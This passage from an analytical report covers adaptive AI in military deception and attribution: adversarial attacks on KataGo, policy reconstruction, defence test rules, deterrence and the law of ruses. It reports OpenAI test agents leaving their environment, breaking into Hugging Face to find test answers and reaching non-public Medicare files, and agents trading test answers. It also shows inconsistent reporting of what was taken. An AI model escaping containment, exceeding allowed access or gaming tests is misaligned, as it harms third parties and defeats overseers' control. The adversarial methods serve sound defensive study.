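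Rice's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. This is little help in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory can hold 2^8192 different patterns, a number with more than 2,400 digits, and a checker cannot go through them one by one.

A more practical design pairs the changing policy with a small, fixed guard program that allows or blocks each action the policy proposes. If engineers prove that the guard blocks every transmission on emergency frequencies, the proof holds for all later versions of the policy, as long as the policy cannot alter the guard or reach the transmitter without it.

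This works well for limits on frequency, area or time, which the guard can check directly. A rule against firing on ambulances is much harder to enforce, because the guard has to recognise an ambulance. Even a limit on area fails if the enemy sends false navigation signals and the machine miscalculates its position. The engineers' proof would still be correct, but it covers only how the program responds to its inputs, and deception changes the inputs.

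### Simple weaknesses in superhuman programs

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat it. The attacking programs could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, which stayed fixed.

The first attack caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing early and trained another attacker.

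This second program lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the program still won 72% of games.

Amateurs can beat the attacking programs at Go, so KataGo's record against strong opponents was a bad guide to how it would do against these programs. A tester could have watched thousands of games between experts without seeing the kind of ring that defeats KataGo.

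Both players in Go see the whole board, and KataGo loses because it misjudges a visible danger. The attack still fits the functional definition of deception, because the attacker gains by leading KataGo to miss something true.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. After a year of this, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but retrained attackers still beat it. One of them used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version.

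For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against attackers from earlier rounds. It did much worse against the ninth-round attacker and against a new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions.

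The table shows how often new attackers won. A search step is roughly one position that KataGo examines before moving, and 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

| Defended program | New attacker | KataGo's search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
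| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |

The new attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. It still relied on a ring of stones, but one with an unfamiliar shape. People can easily learn to defend against all of these rings, but KataGo did not generalise from one shape to the next.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat this program too, so the original type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may never learn to punish a mistake it also makes.

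In the nine-round experiment, each retrained KataGo could beat the attack it had trained against, so a defender that changes its policy can make an enemy's preparations useless. But the weakness survived in new forms. The fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 search steps after 500 days of computing on one graphics processor, or five days on a hundred. A defender that changed every day might stay ahead of such an attacker if its new versions did not share the old weakness, but it would have only a day to test each one.

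More search did make KataGo harder to beat. The fresh attacker needed slightly more than four times as much training to keep winning when KataGo went from 256 search steps to 1,024. An operator can add search without changing the policy, so earlier tests keep their value, but the extra search takes time that a machine in combat may not have.

### Reconstructing a strategy from its behaviour

The Go attackers could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, but an enemy without a copy of a system has to infer its policy from its behavior. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this with 75 hidden programs. Other language models had written the programs for five of the games in *CodeClash*, including poker and tank combat. The programs were among the strongest in each game and were up to 443 lines long.

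A model had five rounds to reconstruct each hidden program. In each round, it saw the program play against 20 opponents. It could also write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, to force the program into situations meant to reveal its behavior. It then revised its reconstruction.

Rahmani and colleagues scored each reconstruction by giving it and the target program the same situations and comparing their actions. The difference ranges from 0 for the same action to 1 for a completely different one. In poker, a bet of 90 chips counts as close to a bet of 100, but folding does not. Each model began with a simple starter program. If the average difference from the target was 0.50 for the starter and 0.14 for the reconstruction, the model had reduced the difference by 72%.

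Of the twelve models, GPT-5 did best, closing 72%, and GPT-oss-120b did worst, closing 34%. These figures are not the share of moves a model could predict exactly. They also come from each model's best round, and an enemy in a real conflict might not know which of its guesses was best.

In a game where players steer snakes towards food, GPT-5 worked out that its target first ruled out unsafe moves, then headed for the nearest food, and moved vertically if two routes were equally short. Even such a small habit would let an opponent predict the next move.

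Target programs that played well were barely harder to reconstruct than weaker ones (rank correlation 0.10). Reconstruction could also be cheap, since one of the smaller models closed 51% of the distance for six cents per target.

Probes helped only modestly when Rahmani and colleagues compared four models with and without them. DeepSeek v4 Pro's average difference from the target fell from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15, while the other two models gained almost nothing. Most of the information came from watching ordinary games. A military unit that refused to react to an enemy's probes would therefore still reveal a good deal through its normal operations.

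Models also did better at writing programs to beat the target when they received their own reconstructions, and the weaker models gained most.

Every target in RevengeBench kept the same code throughout, although some reacted to their opponents within a game. If a target rewrote itself between rounds, the model would be combining evidence from several different programs. Its reconstruction might quickly go out of date, or it might still describe the target's behaviour, since the Core War champions came to fight somewhat alike even though their code stayed different. A target could also behave differently whenever it recognised a probe. RevengeBench does not show how well that would work, because its hidden programs were written to win matches rather than to mislead an observer.

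### When a weapon changes after approval

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive does not specify how much change that takes. If an armed drone retrains part of its neural network during a mission, officials could treat every new set of weights as a changed algorithm, which would make such learning impossible in practice. They could instead approve the learning process once, with limits on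 what it may change. That would be workable, but the approval could become a formality.

Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must check that no change has weakened its critical safety features, and each new operating state needs its own tests. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover these tests. The directive also requires reviewers to confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It provides for rapid changes made by people but has no separate procedure for a weapon that changes itself during a mission.

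Much of the deception described in earlier sections would fall outside this review. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, such as network defenders, or to unarmed platforms, such as honey drones and dummy vehicles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt from senior approval, and a jammer aimed at a radar would seem to qualify for that exemption.

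The Pentagon's test manual has a similar gap. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, the methods that trained the honey drones and rewrote the Core War programs. Officials plan to extend it when test procedures for these methods mature. More broadly, a guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

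For the systems it covers, the manual requires plans that state when, how and how often a model will train, including during tests. Testers must also support ways to shut a system down or return it to an earlier version if it performs badly. Returning to an earlier version makes sense after a faulty update, but it may not help against a new enemy attack, because in the Go experiments, attackers trained against a new version of KataGo could usually beat the older versions too.

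The manual requires survivability tests to include attempts to mislead the AI. Testers could follow Wang and colleagues' example and train an attacker against a frozen copy of the system before an enemy does. If the system then rewrote itself, they would need to repeat this training. In the Go experiments, training a successful new attacker took from less than 5% to 26% of the compute used to train the defended program.

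Lawyers also have to decide when a changed weapon counts as a new one. The directive requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions similarly requires many other states to examine whether a new weapon would break international law. Neither text addresses weapons that retrain themselves. A lawyer cannot review versions that do not exist yet, but could review a fixed guard and the limits it enforces.

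### Pressure for faster approval

US policy put more weight on speed in 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan discussed the directive in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, so a newer text may since have replaced the provisions described above.

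The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, and also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It bars companies and enemies from materially changing a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would cover a supplier who replaces the language model behind a defence program, but the memorandum does not mention a system that changes itself.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he worried a hurried update might shorten testing. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent enemies from manipulating new weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians. He argued that an enemy might do this because such an incident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces. The Go experiments make the concern more plausible, because the attacker there only had to find one kind of situation that its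 opponent handled badly and did not have to be stronger in general.

The Senate Armed Services Committee was more cautious in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and set up a record of failures and near misses. It would also require the Pentagon's test office to ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two thirds.

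Two later measures treat changes differently. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes software development rules that the Pentagon put into force in September. They require a person to review and approve any change an AI makes to functions critical for security or safety. This would stop the guard program in the opening section's example from installing new versions of such functions by itself. However, the rules refer to code and scripts, and a jammer that retrains its network changes its weights without writing code.

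The other measure covers defences against drones. Under a memo of 28 September, a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This saves time when two services buy the same interceptor. If the interceptor rewrote its own tactics, someone would have to do much of a safety review on each new version to know whether the change was material.

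The memo also asks lawyers to finish their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. A 10-day review would take up most of a learning cycle for drones in Ukraine, which lasted about two weeks in 2025. Lawyers could not review each version of software that changes within minutes, as DARPA's BLADE did in tests. Reviews could keep up only if they were automatic or covered limits that stay fixed while the tactics change.

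### Deterrence and escalation

In a crisis, a state usually wants its enemy to expect retaliation if it attacks and none if it holds back. Machines that change their tactics could make this harder to convey. A radar crew that sees an unfamiliar kind of jamming may not know whether a government ordered it, the jammer learned it or something went wrong. The machine's past behaviour may not help much. In Payne's crisis games, for example, GPT-5.2 abandoned its earlier restraint against Claude near the deadline. Even an honest government may be unable to say what its own machine will do next if that machine rewrites itself.

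Others have long argued that unpredictability deters. A state may be unwilling to start a nuclear war deliberately over a minor provocation, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. But it can credibly create a risk that events will escalate beyond its control. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

Suppose a rival would gain 1 point from a successful challenge and lose 20 points in a war. If a challenge carries a 5% risk of war and restraint carries none, the challenge is worth

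0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05,

and the rival does slightly better by holding back. A small risk is enough to deter.

Now suppose the machine is so erratic that the risk of war is 5% whatever the rival does. A challenge is still worth −0.05, but restraint is now worth −1, because the rival runs the same risk and gains nothing, so it should go ahead with the challenge. To deter the rival, the risk after a challenge would have to exceed 9.5%.

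Chance therefore deters only if restraint makes the rival safer and the rival knows this. An adaptive weapon could meet that condition if its tactics were unpredictable but its limits were fixed. For example, its route and timing might be impossible to foresee, while a guard program stopped it from firing first.

The rival would still have to believe that the guard exists. A government is unlikely to let an enemy inspect its weapons' code, and it could claim to have a guard without having one. Crawford's argument that such messages carry no information assumes that the two sides have completely opposed interests. In a crisis both sides usually want to avoid war, so an honest statement may be somewhat credible. But each side also has a reason to overstate the limits on its weapons if this would make the other less vigilant.

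In the model by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, deliberate vagueness did not always deter attackers, even though the state could choose how much noise to send. A state whose machines behave in ways it did not expect cannot make that choice.

Speed adds to the danger, because two machines could respond to each other several times before an official understood the first exchange. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Someone monitoring a machine has to recognise when it is behaving abnormally, which is harder if it rewrote its tactics an hour ago and nobody has yet seen how the new version normally behaves.

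After an accident, a record of what the machine detected and why it fired would help a government convince its rival that it had not ordered the attack. The Senate committee's draft would require weapons to keep such records, although a rival might suspect that the government had altered them.

The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, a person would have to order a nuclear strike, but could do so on the advice of a system whose rules had changed since its last test.

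## Working out who is behind an adaptive attack

A government must know whose machine attacked it before it can judge any explanation from the other side. Finding this out is called attribution, and investigators do it in stages. They may identify the machine that sent the malicious traffic, then the person or group that operated it, and then the organisation or state behind the operator. The machine may belong to another victim, and the operator may be a criminal, a contractor or an intelligence officer.

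Doubt builds up with each layer. If investigators are 95% sure they have identified the right machine, 90% sure of the operator given that machine, and 80% sure of the sponsor given that operator, the probability that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%.

Investigators compare the attacker's code with earlier malware and trace the servers, domain names and accounts behind the attack. They also look for habits, such as a favourite password or a recurring spelling mistake. Working hours can suggest a time zone, and the choice of targets can suggest who stood to gain. Intelligence agencies may also have intercepted messages or human sources, but they seldom publish this evidence, so outsiders often cannot check a government's accusation.

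### What imitation costs the investigator

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence is worth. The odds that group X carried out an attack, after an investigator finds some trait in it, are

odds before × (chance of the trait if X did it ÷ chance of the trait if someone else did).

Suppose attacker X uses an unusual encryption routine in 80% of its attacks, and other attackers use it in 4% of theirs. An attack by X is 20 times as likely to use the routine as an attack by someone else. If an investigator starts with even odds that X was responsible, finding the routine raises them to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If other attackers copy the routine and use it in 40% of their attacks, the ratio falls to 2, and finding the routine raises the probability to only 67%.

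X may respond by using the routine less. If X's share drops to 20% while the imitators' stays at 40%, the ratio is 1/2, and finding the routine becomes evidence against X's involvement. The starting odds also matter, as the table shows for ten equally likely suspects.

| How much likelier the trait is from X | Probability of X, from even odds | Probability of X, from ten equal suspects |
|---|---|---|
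| 20 times | 95% | 69% |
| 2 times | 67% | 18% |
| Half as likely | 33% | 5% |

With a ratio of 2, the investigator needs five independent traits to get from even odds to more than 95%. But an imitator who copies one trait from a published report on X can copy the others from the same report. The traits are then not independent, and an investigator who counts each one separately will be too confident.

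Attackers have imitated other groups' malware for years. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics. The file contained a hidden record of which versions of Microsoft's programming tools had built it, and this record seemed to match malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the record, because it listed an old version of the tools while the code came from a much later one. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the attack.

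The forgers chose a trait that few investigators expected anyone to fake, but failed to make it consistent with the rest of the file. An attacker with a program-evolution loop could test each new version against published attribution methods and keep the ones that pointed most strongly to someone else. No public case shows an attacker doing this. Such a loop could remove only the contradictions that its tests can detect.

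### New traces for old ones

An agent that writes fresh code for every step leaves investigators less to compare with earlier malware. But it also produces a lot of text, which can contain recognisable patterns. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, looked for agents that had used a public wiki to trade answers on a test. Wiedermann-Möller had an AI agent search for the odd names they gave themselves and the phrases they reused. A group of volunteers has since traced likely activity by such agents, which they believe to be OpenAI's, to at least 14 websites.

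Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than similar wording that the same people built two attacking agents. Agents built by different people may behave alike because they solved the same problem, as the Core War champions did.

Shared commercial models also make coding style less useful for identifying an attacker. If two groups use the same model, both may leave the same chatty comments in their code, so the comments cannot help an investigator tell them apart. The groups' instructions to the model are more likely to differ, and the company that runs the model may have a record of those instructions and of the account and internet address they came from.

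Some malware also operates without a server run by the attacker. Defenders usually look for the address of a command-and-control server, block it and share it with others, according to Help Net Security. CLOSEDQUORUM has no such server because it takes its orders from a vote among commercial models. The copy that Talos studied had no real keys to accounts with the models' providers, but a working copy would have to contain them, and those accounts could lead to a customer. Investigators might need help from several countries to trace the accounts, since DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese models, Mistral's are French and Gemini is American.

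A real access key used in an attack may belong to someone other than the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes an attacking agent that searches the internet for exposed AI services and runs on them at their owners' expense. This hides the attacker's identity and avoids bans on the attacker's own account. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) reports that criminals sell stolen model access on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that providers count to measure use.

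A thief who runs an agent on someone else's AI service has to send the agent's instructions to that service. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec used a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service to capture one agent's full instructions, including descriptions of about 74 tools. The instructions show a lot about how the agent works but don't identify who wrote them.

Keys can also become public. Fortune (2026) reports that agents sent so many requests to a Vanderbilt University news page that their queries, along with one user's access key, appeared in the university's public statistics. It also quotes a warning that "almost anyone" could have acquired such keys. A key is therefore good evidence of which account an agent used, but weaker evidence of who was using that account.

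If an attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, on private hardware, no model provider has a log of its use. Investigators then have to rely on the victim's records, those of any outside services the agent used, and intelligence.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In mid-July 2026, its detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, found an intruder by connecting several signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intruder as an autonomous agent system that worked from many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and kept moving its control points between public services.

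Hugging Face knew what kind of attacker it faced but not who controlled it. It suspected that the attacker was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to the police.

Both suspicions were wrong. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, and agents running on those models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, looking for the test answers. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of an explanation that nobody has considered. Hugging Face was like the defender in the hypergame example who didn't know that a third target existed.

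At first, OpenAI did not suspect itself either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in its research network. Staff linked the activity to a cybersecurity test but did not connect it to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

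This match was much harder to fake than a resemblance between two pieces of code. A forger could have planted the server's name at Hugging Face and copied credentials that were already exposed online. But to frame OpenAI convincingly, they would also have had to leave traces of the same storage account inside OpenAI's network. Each company privately held half of the evidence, and neither could have identified the source as confidently alone.

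OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That claim seems to give OpenAI too much credit, because the technical report dates its alert to three days after Hugging Face had published its account. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when responders traced suspicious network activity to the same type of test but advised that the test could continue.

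Hugging Face was able to reconstruct the attack in detail even though the agents' infrastructure changed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that the agent had left on a sandbox. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

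Some traditional clues would have misled investigators here. The theft of credentials and private data suggests crime or espionage, but the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Investigators also can't infer an operator's time zone from an agent that works around the clock. Hugging Face wrote that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity". Since the agents were trying to cheat, some of those apparent decoys may have been failed attempts.

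### The Medicare portal, June 2026

During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the access.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The intrusion happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a review of billions of earlier runs. The company had documented the intrusion by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after it happened.

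The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws, and its subject was a "security vulnerability". Staff saw it almost 36 hours later and began to investigate a "potential vulnerability". The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. Detection failed, and then communication, but nobody had to work out who was behind the incident because OpenAI had identified its model as the source from the start.

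Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 24 September. The government's inquiry will also examine why government systems failed to detect the agent, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

OpenAI's account of what the agent took also changed. In the September email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the statement, which lists credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI still said that the model had not accessed individual patient records.

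Researchers even disagreed about whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the portal directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The agent might have got in by following those directions, but OpenAI said three days later that the model had also run commands and written files. Martin suggests that the portal may have created some files itself when it drew charts. The agent's logs could show how far it went beyond normal use, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote.

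### Who can read the logs

Attribution is probably becoming harder. One of the main ways investigators identify an attacker is by comparing the code with code from earlier attacks, which they can't do when the code is newly written. Another of their main comparisons becomes less reliable when attackers use the same models, and stolen accounts point to the wrong people. Language models could also make it easier to imitate another group's style.

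Agents can also make attribution easier, because using them creates records. Someone who directs an agent through a commercial model has to send at least part of the plan to the provider in writing, whereas an intruder working without one can keep the plan private. Providers can search these records on a scale no police force could match. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. In its reports, Google has linked some use of its Gemini models to a hacking group backed by the Iranian state, which suggests that such records can sometimes help identify a sponsor as well as an account.

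A provider can search its own logs at any time, but a victim has to ask for access and may not know which provider to approach. Police can seek a court order, but one country's courts may have no power over a company in another. Governments may also have intelligence that they cannot share with the victim or the public.

Outside researchers have to work from public traces, which can be informative. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used the public records of a website-scanning service to link attempted intrusions in May and June to agents that researchers had already attributed to OpenAI. The targets included an Australian health institute and a university library in New Mexico. OpenAI told Martin that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating, which supports Transluce's method but does not confirm every link.

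In both the Hugging Face and the Medicare cases, the company responsible for the agents also had the best evidence. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened at Hugging Face. In the Medicare case, Australia had to wait for OpenAI to come forward. At the hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI was extending its review back to tests from November 2025. OpenAI had already begun reporting faster, alerting New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

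A reporting rule would help most with companies that keep full logs and obey the law. A hostile intelligence service could run an open-weight model on its own computers and would have no reason to report anything. Provider records are therefore likely to make careless criminals and accidental intrusions easier to trace, while capable states become harder to identify from technical evidence alone. Investigators would then rely more on intelligence and on attackers' mistakes, like the one in Olympic Destroyer.

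### When nobody ordered the attack

Suppose the victim had been a defence ministry and the agents had escaped from a rival state's laboratory. The ministry might correctly identify the machines, the laboratory and the state, but wrongly conclude that someone had ordered an attack. It would therefore have to establish intent as well as identity before retaliating.

Suppose retaliating against a deliberate attacker gains the ministry 1 point and retaliating over an accident loses it 4. Retaliation is then worthwhile only if the probability of a deliberate attack is above 80%. If the ministry is 95% sure which state the agents came from, and knows that a third of such intrusions are accidents, that probability is only about 63%. Before agents could cause such accidents, being 95% sure of the state might have been enough.

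The rival's explanation would not help much if it came only after the ministry had discovered the intrusion, because a guilty state would also claim an accident. An unprompted warning is more convincing, since a spy who wants to keep access to a network has a strong reason to hide it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was such a warning, despite the delay. The agent's original instructions would be even better evidence, but a state would be reluctant to hand over the logs of a secret weapons programme to prove its innocence.

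If governments accepted every claim of an accident, they would reward carelessness and give deliberate attackers an easy excuse. Werner argues in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that an organisation that builds an autonomous system, tests it with fewer restraints and fails to contain it is accountable for all three decisions. Werner works for a security company, TrendMicro, but the argument does not depend on its products. Penalties for poor containment can encourage care even when nobody intended harm.

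The responses in 2026 were closer to this than to retaliation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his government set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging it had knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight. Whether a state would be legally responsible for an agent that acted without orders is a separate question.

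Australia could take its time because the intrusion had ended three months before the public heard of it. A government that found unknown agents in its air-defence network during a crisis might have only minutes. Even Hugging Face and OpenAI, which were on good terms, needed a week to compare their records.

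## Lawful ruses, unlawful deception and responsibility

Once a government has worked out whose machine deceived it, it still has to decide whether the deception was illegal. Most deception in war is legal. The main rules are in Articles 37 to 39 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a supplement to the Geneva Conventions that mainly covers wars between states.

Article 37 permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. An inflatable tank is a lawful ruse even if the enemy wastes a missile on it. So is a fake military network, or a honeypot that poses as an army server. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a legal exercise from NATO's cyber defence centre, a state builds layers of fake military systems, and enemy hackers lose time breaking into them while real attacks go unanswered.

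The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing someone by perfidy, which means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that trust. A soldier who raises a white flag and then shoots the people who come to accept the surrender commits perfidy. The prohibition does not cover deception that only destroys property or has effects only in cyberspace, according to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, also does not accept that customary law forbids capture by perfidy.

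Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and similar emblems, even if no one is harmed. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks this rule whether or not anyone was going to attack the truck.

Article 39 bans every use of neutral countries' flags, military emblems and uniforms in an armed conflict, so a supply convoy may not drive under a neutral flag. The ban on enemy signs is narrower. It applies during attacks and whenever the signs would shield, favour, protect or impede military operations, so soldiers may not storm a bridge in enemy uniform. The article does not change the older rules on spying and on flags at sea.

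### A defender that learns to pose as the Red Cross

These rules assume that a person chooses the disguise. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence-technology company, questioned that assumption in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025; IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict). They argue that a program defending a military network could learn by itself to pose as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

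For this to happen, the program must be able to learn that the disguise reduces attacks. It might find in past records that attackers hit ICRC systems less often, or read on the internet that the ICRC enjoys special protection. It must also be able to create false identities, which is not very different from placing decoys, as many experimental defenders already do. Finally, its reward must not penalize the disguise. If engineers reward it only for reducing successful attacks, the reward does not distinguish the emblem from other camouflage.

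The argument also depends on how many attackers respect the emblem. Suppose a network faces 100 attacks a week, and the disguise stops every attacker who obeys the law. If 60 of the attacks come from such attackers, the disguise works better than an ordinary decoy that stops 10 attacks, but if only 5 do, the decoy works better. If a program practises against simulated attackers that ignore identities, the disguise stops none of them, so training does not reward it. A defender built on a language model would not need this practice, since it could get the idea from its training text.

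Kwik and Wiese offer a reasoned scenario, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) trains defenders that can only place a decoy, remove one or do nothing, so they cannot choose whom to imitate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests whether language models follow the law when they make military decisions, but its questions concern the choice of targets and the tolerance of civilian deaths. The scenario may also be some way from practice, since *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* described autonomous defence agents in April 2024 as "still not used in practice".

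### How the law treats each disguise

Kwik and Wiese conclude that posing as the Red Cross would be illegal even if no operator intended or foresaw it. They cite a legal commentary according to which improper use of the emblem is a breach whether or not the deception succeeds. This shows that a breach doesn't depend on the result, but leaves open whether it requires intent.

The wording of Article 38 supports them better. Its first sentence bans improper use of the red cross without mentioning intent. The next sentence bans only deliberate misuse of other signs, such as the flag of truce and the emblem for cultural property. A program that posed as a protected museum without anyone's knowledge might therefore not break the article, although one that posed as the Red Cross would.

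It is less certain that the article covers digital signs. CCDCOE considers a state that hacks a Red Cross aid app and announces a false aid delivery beside a bridge, so that crowds of civilians block enemy reinforcements. It finds that this arguably breaks the law, partly because the law protects the words "Red Cross" themselves. A decoy website with the Red Cross's name on it would be similar. A decoy that copied only the organisation's typical network traffic pattern would show no name or emblem, and Kwik and Wiese accept that lawyers may have to judge such tricks case by case.

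A program can probably pose as a civilian company lawfully if it only defends its network. The Protocol forbids feigning civilian status mainly as a way to kill, injure or capture, so Kwik and Wiese compare defensive disguise to camouflage. This distinction would be hard to apply if the network also guided weapons, because the disguise would protect the attack as well as the data.

Kwik and Wiese also report a disagreement over whether the law forbids posing as the enemy only in support of an attack, or also forbids using enemy signs to shield military operations. Article 39 expressly covers shielding, so the disagreement, as CCDCOE points out, is about customary law, which matters most for states outside the treaty.

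States that have joined the treaty face a different uncertainty, over what counts as an enemy emblem. CCDCOE gives the example of a state that hacks its enemy's tracking system and swaps the two armies' symbols, so that enemy pilots call off an air strike. Whether the state has misused an emblem depends on whether symbols on a screen count, or only physical objects such as flags and uniforms. Some lawyers who would count screen symbols might still exclude passwords or codes, which no person sees as a sign of nationality.

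The table applies these rules to four disguises that a military network might adopt.

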